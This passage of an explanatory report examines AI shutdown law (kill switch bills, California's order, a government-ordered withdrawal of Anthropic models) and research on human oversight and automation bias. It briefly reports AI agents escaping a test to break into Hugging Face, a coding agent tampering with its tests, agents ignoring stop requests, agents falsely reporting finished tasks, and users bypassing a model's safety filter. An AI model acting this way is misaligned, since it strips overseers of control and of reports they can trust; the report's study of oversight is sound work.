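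A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the same fine as a business expense, at least for a while.

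### What the bill would and wouldn't reach

The four kinds of incident differ greatly in seriousness. The second requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage, while the fourth might include a coding agent that tampers with its own tests to get a pass. This breadth lets the government act on concealment or sabotage before anyone gets hurt. It could also produce a very large number of reports, since companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. If agents ignored 1 per cent of verified stop requests, which is within the range Biyani and colleagues measured, a million requests would produce 10,000 failures. The bill doesn't make clear whether continuing after a stop request counts as "interference".

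The exclusion for testing is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The leading kill switch bill might therefore not cover the incident that did most to put kill switches on the political agenda. It may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, because it applies to technology that a company makes available to others.

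Models with downloadable weights are a third gap. In an article on his office's website, Rep. Lieu says the bill as written would not affect them and calls them a difficult problem. Once people have copied a model to their own computers, its developer can no longer shut those copies down.

The order also has to go through the company, so the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven businesses, as DW, the German international broadcaster, points out. Most regulation relies on such cooperation too, and the fines and inspections are there to secure it. The problem is more serious when the company doesn't know which of its agents is responsible, as happened at OpenAI. An order to stop "the system" would then mean either waiting for an investigation or halting everything.

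By early October the bill had gained more cosponsors from both parties, but the House had not held a recorded vote on it. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite kill switch legislation from Representative Kean.

### The Senate and California

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build a shutdown switch, but would leave the developer responsible for deciding when to activate it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, but the bill could still go through the ordinary process.

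Paul argued that a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their analysis of prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a delay. Paul's objection has some merit when a bill covers "advanced" AI in general. The House bill mostly avoids this problem because it regulates only the biggest developers, but doctors could still lose software that runs on a model the government orders shut down.

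In September, Senator Bernie Sanders also had a proposal to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on either proposal or on Kennedy's bill.

California has not adopted a kill switch either. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revives part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The new order does not yet require a shutoff but calls for experts to consider one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). State agencies had until 16 November to make recommendations (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order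 Sets Nov 16 Deadline*).

California Governor Gavin Newsom named four advisers on 23 September, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. His announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), lists two proposals under consideration: the emergency shutoff, and independent reviewers inside AI companies to check their safety claims. The reviewers may matter more, because a state that has to rely on a company's own account of an incident will struggle to decide whether to order a shutdown.

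| Measure | Who decides on a stop | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The company using the system | Reason to think that it may present a risk | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | One senator blocked fast-track passage in September 2026 |
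| California's executive order | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Recommendations due in November 2026 |

### How little existing law covers

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. In the United States, Congress has not created a general power to stop AI systems, and state AI laws deal with reporting, assessment and disclosure.

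The count of seven measures what the texts require, not how often anyone stops a system. A country can also use older powers, such as consumer protection law or a court injunction. Still, the three omissions matter in practice. At Lac-Mégantic, responders shut down a burning locomotive without securing the rest of the train, which later rolled away and derailed. OpenAI's staff accidentally erased their agents' message board while repairing a server.

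Of Perez's three points, the House bill addresses evidence well, because it requires companies to preserve weights and operating data. It does less on coordination. The government would have to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but its orders would go to one company at a time, with no procedure for an agent that runs across several. The bill has no rules on the third point, restarting.

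Perez proposes a duty to maintain shutdown controls at every point where an agent can be halted, along with emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need for a shutdown decision. He also wants fallbacks that work without AI, because he assumes some shutdowns will fail. These fallbacks address the loss of human skill, which most kill switch bills ignore.

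### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government has already brought about a large AI shutdown without a kill switch law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme run with the government. In the public version, filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

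Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The government said someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding and never published the order or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

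Outsiders can't tell who was right. The government may have had evidence that it could not safely publish, since a detailed description of a bypass would help people use it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Both are reasons to show the evidence to a judge or an independent evaluator, but nothing in the process required the government to do so.

The order also hurt some of the people it was presumably meant to protect. The cyber-defenders lost Mythos, which they were using to find weaknesses before attackers did, and ordinary users lost Fable for 19 days. Anthropic restored access in stages and put Fable back on the market worldwide on 1 July, after training a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez points out that this reopening was staged and conditional on evidence, and that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of process.

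The House bill might not have authorised this order. It doesn't obviously cover users getting around a filter, because the model neither hid anything nor pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had shown that harm resulted. If the bill had been the government's only authority to act, Fable would probably have stayed online until something worse happened. But the bill doesn't repeal export controls, so an official who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still use those controls instead.

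The government also gets companies to comply without issuing an order. In the same month, it asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest, on the basis of voluntary agreements. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse, and a request is harder to challenge in court than an order.

### Whether governments should have the power

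A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no law now guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes control. That is a good argument for requiring developers to have that ability. The separate argument for letting a government order a shutdown depends mainly on whether companies will shut systems down when they should.

Companies often have reasons not to shut down the AI systems they run, since an outage costs them money while other people may bear most of the harm. OpenAI let its tests continue after its security systems twice flagged suspicious activity. People harmed by a system usually have no access to its controls, as Hugging Face found. An authority with reports from both companies might have connected the attack to OpenAI's tests sooner, although a 15-day reporting deadline would have been much too long.

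Perez's study of incidents partly supports the case for legal shutdown powers. When systems caused harms such as fraud and biased scoring, people usually lacked the authority to stop them, and a law can grant that authority. But emergency powers meant for runaway models or incidents that kill ten people wouldn't help much with a biased hiring tool.

Opponents worry first about error. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Officials know less about a model than its developer does, so they are more likely to give a broad order that does needless damage.

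Government officials don't necessarily have a lower threshold than companies, either, if they count everyone's losses. Suppose the outage costs the company $8 million and its customers another $52 million, and would prevent a $100 million harm, of which the company would have to pay only $20 million. Dividing the cost of the outage by the cost of the harm gives each side's threshold:

*company: 8 / 20 = 40 per cent*

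*government: (8 + 52) / 100 = 60 per cent*

The government should then wait longer than the company, because it counts both the customers' outage and the victims' harm. If customers would lose only $2 million, the government's threshold falls to 10 per cent. So the argument that governments will be more careful holds mostly when the harm to outsiders is large compared with the disruption. The disruption grows as more hospitals and banks depend on the same few models.

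Officials could also abuse this power. They could threaten to shut down a chatbot that gives unwelcome answers about the government, or delay one company's product to help a rival. The House bill offers some protection, since orders must be proportionate, Congress gets a report and a court can review them. But the official who gave the order reviews it first, silence counts as a refusal, and a commercial model could lose its customers before a court hears the case. Emergency orders could instead expire after a few days unless a judge has seen the evidence and agreed to extend them. The grounding of the 737 MAX rightly had no end date, but by then two crashes had made the reason for it fairly clear.

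In June, the United States government used an export law to stop a major model on undisclosed evidence. A statutory shutdown power would improve on this if it were narrow and required published reasons and a quick independent review. A broad power without those safeguards would mostly make it easier for the government to repeat what it did in June.

### Supervisors as a legal safeguard

Any such emergency power is for rare cases. For everyday harms, the law relies much more on people like the recruiter who reviews the software's rejections. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds three main approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm. A third group requires human involvement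 to be "meaningful", for example by giving officials training or explanations.

Green argues that each approach requires people to do something they mostly can't. A rule against solely automated decisions still allows officials to rubber-stamp an algorithm's output. Officials with discretion often override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations and training don't reliably help them tell good advice from bad. The experiments on automation bias also support this argument.

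He also thinks these policies do harm. An agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can reassure critics that a human makes the final decision, so a rule meant to restrain the algorithm helps legitimise it. When something goes wrong, attention shifts from the agency and the vendor to the official who signed off on the decision.

His alternative is institutional oversight, which has two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would move the burden of proof from an algorithm's opponents to the agency that wants it.

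This seems right about the burden of proof. If a vendor relies on recruiters to catch unfair rejections, it is reasonable to ask how many they catch. An office can find out by planting known errors among real decisions. Article 14 could require such a test but doesn't.

Institutional review also has weaknesses. Reviewers have limited time to read many technical documents, and an agency can produce an impressive justification for a bad system. Few members of the public will turn up to discuss routine software, such as a system for parking permits. Green wrote about governments, but a private hiring office has no electorate to consult, so a regulator or a works council would have to stand in for one. Reviewers who assess software before adoption also can't detect problems that begin later, such as the software starting to reject older applicants, so somebody still has to watch for these and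 be able to act.

### The nearest person takes the blame

A supervisor who can't prevent a failure may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can, by design or by accident, absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

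One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The operators and pilots made real mistakes, but in situations that other people had designed.

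The Tempe crash fits the pattern well. Uber had removed several safeguards, but prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The Uber operator bore some of the blame, because she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. But Elish's concept doesn't require the operator to be innocent. It concerns whether each party's blame is in proportion to its control, and Uber had much more control over the braking software than she did.

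Article 26 places the duties on the company, so the EU Act does not itself make the recruiter in the hiring office legally responsible for a missed error, though her employer may still discipline her for it. She is less likely to be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent if she has real authority to suspend the software, enough time to read the applications and a written record of any request that her manager refused. The record takes little effort to keep, and without it a later inquiry will find that she approved the result but won't find who decided to give her 200 applications a day.

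### Other reasons to keep a person involved

There are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise lawmakers who add a human to an automated system and assume that this will combine the strengths of both. But they also list other roles for the human, who can explain a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, answer for the outcome, slow a process down, or help people deal with the system.

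This partly answers Green. A rejected applicant might value a conversation with someone who has read her application, even if that person is no better than the software at predicting who will do the job well. A test of error rates would not measure this benefit. People may reasonably want a human judge in a criminal court for similar reasons.

The roles need different arrangements, and some roles conflict. A recruiter who talks to each applicant will process fewer applications, so she has less time to look for patterns of unfairness. Someone whose job is to slow a process down will annoy customers who want a quick answer. Answering for the outcome is the riskiest role, because a junior employee appointed to it becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want laws to specify what the human is there to do, and to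 regulate the combined system of people and machines so that the human can do it.

| Purpose of the human | What the hiring office would need | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch wrong rejections | Time, independent evidence and the power to reverse them | Plant known errors and count how many staff catch |
| Treat applicants with dignity | Someone who reads the application and listens | Ask rejected applicants |
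| Answer for the outcome | A manager who chose the software and can withdraw it | See who decided to buy it and who can suspend it |
| Take over after a shutdown | Staff who can still score applications by hand | Run a drill without the software |

The stated purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This mainly requires supervisors to catch errors, which the experiments show they do badly. The Act also serves dignity to some extent by requiring companies to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. But this notice doesn't give an applicant anyone to talk to, and a company could comply with a line at the bottom of its rejection email.

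A legislator who adopted this approach would have to admit that some human checks aren't there for safety. If the recruiter's main job is to listen to applicants, the office can't also rely on her to protect against a faulty model. It needs another safeguard, such as limits on what the software may decide or a statistical check on its rejections. Article 14(3) allows the vendor to build such safeguards into the system before anyone uses it. The people who set those safeguards are then responsible for them, although they may never see an application.

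## Setting limits before the system acts and designing for attention

In anticipatory oversight, someone sets an AI agent's rules and limits, and decides when it should call a person, before it starts work. They let it act within those limits, then inspect the results and revise the rules. This approach is meant to avoid two problems. Approving actions one at a time uses up much of the time the agent should save, and a supervisor who relies on a monthly report learns about harm too late to prevent it.

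Engineers control a car's fuel injector in roughly this way, but they could specify every situation it would meet. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, work out what the approach would require for AI agents, whose situations nobody can fully specify in advance. They also want to keep live supervision. The rules include conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and a person intervenes mostly in those cases.

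### A secretary with written rules

Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, arranging meetings, declining unimportant requests and passing on whatever needs her attention. She deals with students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, and owes them different degrees of confidentiality.

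A human secretary would pick up much of this on the job, and the leader could ask whether they saw why something mattered. An AI agent has no such training in the workplace, and talking to it may not change what it does next time. The leader therefore has to write down more than she would for a person. Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda and divide its content into four kinds. A short one might read:

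- Purposes: answer routine messages and arrange meetings. When two people want the same slot, students come before journalists.
- Permissions: book, move and decline meetings. Never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- Considerations: supervising students is a central duty of the job, so short notice alone is no reason to turn a student away.
- Calls for help: ask the leader before declining the same student twice in a month, and whenever an outsider would receive unpublished work.

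Suppose that on Monday a doctoral student asks the agent for a half-hour meeting before Thursday. She also asks it to send the group's draft paper to someone at another university who has offered comments. The only suitable meeting slot, on Wednesday, is already booked for a journalist.

The purposes put the student first, and the permissions allow the agent to move meetings. The consideration about short notice rules out the most obvious excuse for refusing her. The agent offers the journalist another time and books the student for Wednesday. It asks the leader about the draft rather than sending it. She knows the colleague and sends it herself.

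On Friday she notices in the week's record that the agent has moved the same journalist three times. She had never thought about this, so she adds a rule that it must ask her before moving anyone a second time. Baum and colleagues call the repeated cycle a spiral because each inspection can reveal a commitment the leader held but hadn't written down. An inspection can also show where the rules left the agent to choose between two considerations, or where someone else has a fair complaint.

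### Where it can fail

Baum and colleagues name four points at which this arrangement can break down. The student's message could go wrong at any of them.

| Point of failure | What might happen | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader wrote nothing about students, so the agent declines the meeting because the slot is taken | The leader |
| Translation | She wrote the rule, but the software turned it into a filter for the word "student", which the message doesn't contain | The agent's provider |
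| Compliance | The agent received the rule about manuscripts correctly but sends the draft anyway, because the request sounded urgent | The agent's provider |
| Inspection | The record shows that the draft went out, but nobody reads it | The leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

A student who receives a refusal can't tell whether the leader forgot about students, the software garbled the rule or the agent ignored it. To find out, somebody needs the rules as the leader wrote them, the rules as the agent received them, and a log of what the agent did. The agent's own account isn't enough, since some agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't.

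Ordinary software can enforce some rules whatever the agent tries to do. For example, the mail program could block any attempt to send a file from the manuscripts folder to an outside address. No such block exists for the duty to supervise students, so that rule depends on the agent recognising when it applies and giving it weight.

Inspection is also harder than it sounds. An agent that handles 40 items an hour gets through 1,600 in a 40-hour week, and at 30 seconds each the leader would need more than 13 hours to read them all. Suppose that six of those items sent a manuscript to an outsider. If she read a random sample of 50, her chance of seeing at least one of the six would be only

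*1 − (1 − 50/1,600)⁶ ≈ 17 per cent*

A search for every outgoing attachment would find all six, but she would run it only if she were already worried about attachments. Simple counts can help with other problems. If the agent declined 12 of 20 requests from students and 10 of 50 from everyone else, she could compare the rates, 60 and 20 per cent, and see that it refused students more often, which she couldn't tell from any single refusal.

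### From single messages to longer-term plans

Meaningful human control requires a system to track the relevant human reasons. Baum and colleagues use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, and distal reasons, the plans, values and commitments behind many actions. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way correctly every time and still drive as if its owner wanted to arrive quickly, when the owner's plan was to arrive safely.

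The secretary agent can make the same kind of mistake. It declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. The leader would reject this pattern if she saw it, although she might have approved each refusal on its own. Approval prompts wouldn't have helped her, because each one would have covered a single meeting.

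An agent tracks a reason, in the sense used here, if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The leader can test this in a trial run by changing her rule to put journalists ahead of students and checking whether the refusals change. If they don't, the agent wasn't following her rule, even if its behaviour happened to suit her.

The original account of meaningful human control did not specify whose reasons count. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons are those that come with a person's roles. The leader has duties to her students as their supervisor, to her institution as an employee and to a funder as a grant holder. This narrows the question, but roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due. The analysis also assumes one person in charge, so it would need further work to cover the hiring office, where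 a company is responsible and several people share the oversight.

In practice, agents may not notice what matters. Baum and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which language models handled ready-made ethical examples well but struggled to pick out morally relevant details among many irrelevant ones. Newer models may be better at this. Still, an agent can't apply a rule about students if it doesn't realise that a two-line message about "chapter 3" comes from a student.

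### Answering for the outcome

Baum and colleagues claim that whoever sets the rules must answer for harm within their area of responsibility, even if they did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. Someone who is answerable must explain their reasons to the people affected, but doesn't necessarily deserve blame.

The argument starts from the duties that come with a role. A driver must guard against collisions, and a research leader must protect confidential work and look after her students. If she delegates her correspondence to an AI agent, she carries out those duties by writing, checking and revising its rules. When a harm she had a duty to guard against occurs, the student or collaborator who suffered it can ask her to account for those rules, even if she can't work out why the agent acted as it did.

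She may be able to justify what happened by showing that the agent was right to decline the meetings. She may have an excuse if the rules were inadequate but she couldn't reasonably have known that. She could also show that the agent didn't cause the harm or that preventing it wasn't part of her role. If she has no good answer, she may deserve blame.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to answerability without fault. He holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which nobody has when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the leader had an earlier opportunity, because she was able to take precautions against leaks in general even though she couldn't have foreseen this one.

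This reply works well for someone who chose to use an agent and wrote its rules. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker for an employee whose company chose the agent and set most of the rules. She had little chance to take precautions, and at many workplaces a demand for an explanation soon turns into blame. She could end up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out, so the leader and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same leak. They treat who should pay compensation as a separate question and don't settle it. They think their approach is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but leave open whether a company that writes such an agenda might "substantially modify" the system and so take on a provider's legal duties.

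### Luck and the appearance of control

Moral luck is the problem that people seem more or less blameworthy depending on events outside their control. Suppose two leaders write identical rules, but only one ever receives an unusual request that exposes a gap in the rules, and a confidential draft leaks.

Baum and colleagues concede that their approach only shifts this luck, from whether the agent happened to act well on a particular day to whether the rules happened to anticipate the cases that came up. They reply that both leaders are answerable on the same terms, and that luck affects only whether the answer amounts to a justification, an excuse or grounds for blame. This protects the unlucky leader from automatic blame, but she still has to explain herself to an angry collaborator, while nobody asks the lucky leader to explain anything. Regular inspections would narrow the difference,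 since both leaders would have to examine their rules before anything leaked.

The other objection is that the paperwork can create an illusion of control. An office could keep a written agenda, a review schedule and a list of revisions without ever affecting what its agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their requirements don't prevent this illusion, but reply that the requirements make it easier to recognise. The agenda has to give reasons instead of a checklist, inspectors have to look at patterns over time, and the person in charge remains answerable however complete the files are. An outsider could start by asking when an inspection last changed a rule and whether the agent then behaved differently.

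The method also takes a lot of time and attention from the person in charge. It works only if the rules can express reasons, a person can read the records, and revisions take effect promptly. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably don't meet these conditions. If agents can't meet them, and people can't oversee high-risk agents effectively otherwise, the right response is to postpone using high-risk agents.

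### Calling people less often

An agent's call for help is useful only if somebody attends to it. Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for supervisors' fatigue or inattention but tested none of them. Most of the remedies draw on earlier research, and a few are new proposals.

One group of remedies reserves people's attention for decisions that need it. The agent asks for approval only before consequential actions, groups related changes together, and leaves software to check anything that requires no judgement. The request must also be informative. Gaube and colleagues point out that supervisors need the right information and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. For the draft paper, a good request would include the file name, the recipient, the rule that applies, and alternatives such as sending only the abstract.

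Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would remove most prompts, but perhaps not enough. A busy agent might take an irreversible action about every six minutes, and would then still send its supervisor nearly 80 requests in an eight-hour day. A supervisor of five such agents would get nearly 400.

Fewer prompts may not lead to better decisions either. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions a model referred to them were no better at blocking unrequested actions than people who had to approve every action. The experiment didn't test a system that calls someone twice a day, but it doesn't support the idea that people automatically shift the attention they save on routine requests to dangerous ones.

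### Asking for a judgement first

There is more evidence on having people record their own view before they see the AI's. In the hiring office, a recruiter would score an application before the software displayed its score. The software's number then can't influence her first judgement, and the office gets a record of how often she changes her mind.

Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises studies in which these methods reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias when 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking and who may most need the help.

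Explanations do not always reduce overreliance on AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A link to the line of the CV that the software relied on might therefore help a recruiter more than a paragraph of reasoning.

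People who reach the right answer alone may still abandon it when a model gives them a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases first unaided and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6 per cent of the time. These figures don't show whether answering first helped, because that would require a comparison with physicians who saw the advice from the start.

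Designers can also apply forcing methods to an AI agent's plan, which many users trust too readily. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most without increasing mental effort. Participants considered a "what if" prompt more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts by user satisfaction would have picked the less effective one.

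The main drawback is the time this takes. If the recruiter scores every application first, the software saves her no reading. The office could limit the method to borderline cases and a random sample of the rest.

### Rotation, practice and planted errors

Other remedies change the supervisor's working week or test whether they are still paying attention.

| Remedy | In the hiring office | Evidence |
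|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Recruiters alternate between reviewing the software's scores and scoring unaided | Mitchell and colleagues cite older research on moving tasks between people and automation, but did not test rotation with AI agents |
| Practice without AI | Everyone scores some applications by hand each month | It should help preserve skill, but its effect on supervision is uncertain |
| Planted errors | The office inserts known mistakes and counts how many the recruiters catch | Anthropic's study with planted commands showed that they can measure attention, not that they improve it |
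| Separate roles | Nobody who gains from filling a job quickly approves the rejections | This is an argument about incentives, which Mitchell and colleagues did not test |

Someone who uses an AI agent for their own work can hardly separate roles, because the person who wants the task finished also approves each step.

Planted errors are attractive because they still work when the supervisor's judgement is failing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing them could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But the office would need a fair number of them to measure a recruiter's catch rate precisely. If she catches 6 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 per cent. Somebody would also have to remove the planted rejections before they reach real applicants.

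Planting errors might improve attention by making errors more common. When only 10 of the software's 10,000 decisions were wrong, fewer than 2 per cent of those with a warning sign were errors, so a sensible supervisor would ignore the sign. If the office adds 100 planted errors that show the sign as often as real ones do, the share rises to about 17 per cent, and the sign becomes worth investigating. However, 100 of the 110 errors are now planted, and recruiters may become good at finding only those.

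Software can also detect supervisors whose reviews get faster while their approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate employees' performance. Supervisors who know they are being timed can also leave each application open longer.

### Making the work worth doing

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked what supervisors themselves would want. In four workshops, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

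Most of them started by re-marking every answer and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One participant looked for points that the AI had awarded wrongly, and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another tried to prevent students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the others.

The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. All four groups sorted or grouped the answers so they could begin with the important ones, such as those where the AI was least confident or a student had narrowly failed. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, because they wanted to avoid marking everything again. Some wanted to discuss strange answers with colleagues, and one group added a "Board of Shame" for these answers. Others wanted a friendly AI character to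 talk to, though Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias.

Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes jobs satisfying and produced twelve points for designers to consider. They haven't yet tested whether any of these points improves oversight. A short session with twelve people also can't show what someone would want after a year in the job. Baum and colleagues cite the study for the claim that a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that nobody really controlled, but the workshops didn't test that claim.

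Leaving out the accept button and requiring explicit approval for consequential actions suit different tasks, though they seem contradictory. A university can correct a mark next week, so checking a well-chosen selection may be enough. A confidential manuscript needs approval before it is sent, because nobody can undo the disclosure once an outsider has read it.

### Warning cues from other AI models

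Checking the AI's least confident answers first works only if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team posted in June 2026, tested warnings that drew on several models. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

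The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two cues. One cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other showed a rating of each recommendation, as a number and a red, orange or green light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored that physician's diagnostic reasoning.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

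This average covers all six cases, half of which had flawed advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they added about 15 points on the flawed cases (2 × 7.6). If they also made physicians doubt some good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger, but losses on the sound cases partly offset it. The overall score doesn't show which happened. The trial also can't show which cue helped, because physicians saw both or neither. With so much flawed advice, the warnings were justified far more often than they would be with a good product.

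The ratings came from AI models, including the one giving the advice. The trial's registration specified that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each give a confidence rating for a recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three ratings were 100 per cent.

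These models had a reasonable chance of spotting the errors in the trial, because the researchers had inserted them. In a clinic, the advising model would produce the errors itself, and the other models might make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models tested agreed substantially more often. One closely related pair agreed 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

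*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar in a legal test. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often didn't select the right answer.

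A warning light that misses the same error as the system is worse than no light, because a green light may stop a physician from checking. Suppose that 50 recommendations are wrong and, for simplicity, that the light can only be red or green. Suppose also that physicians accept 60 per cent of wrong advice when there is no light, 20 per cent when the light is red and 90 per cent when it is green.

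| Situation | Red lights | Green lights | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lights | – | – | 30 |
| The rating models catch 90 per cent of the errors | 45 | 5 | 13.5 |
| They share 30 of the errors and catch 90 per cent of the rest | 18 | 32 | 32.4 |

With these numbers, the lights do more harm than good unless they turn red for at least 22 of the 50 errors. The trial's rule for a green light was much stricter than this, which should reduce false reassurance. However, three models can all make the same mistake with complete confidence scores.

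Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason for a physician to look harder. A check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion, such as comparing a proposed dose with a drug database and the patient's record, would be a better reason to accept a recommendation than agreement between models. To find out how much the cues would help in a clinic, researchers would have to repeat the trial with mistakes the models make by themselves.

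## Training AI systems to respect human agency

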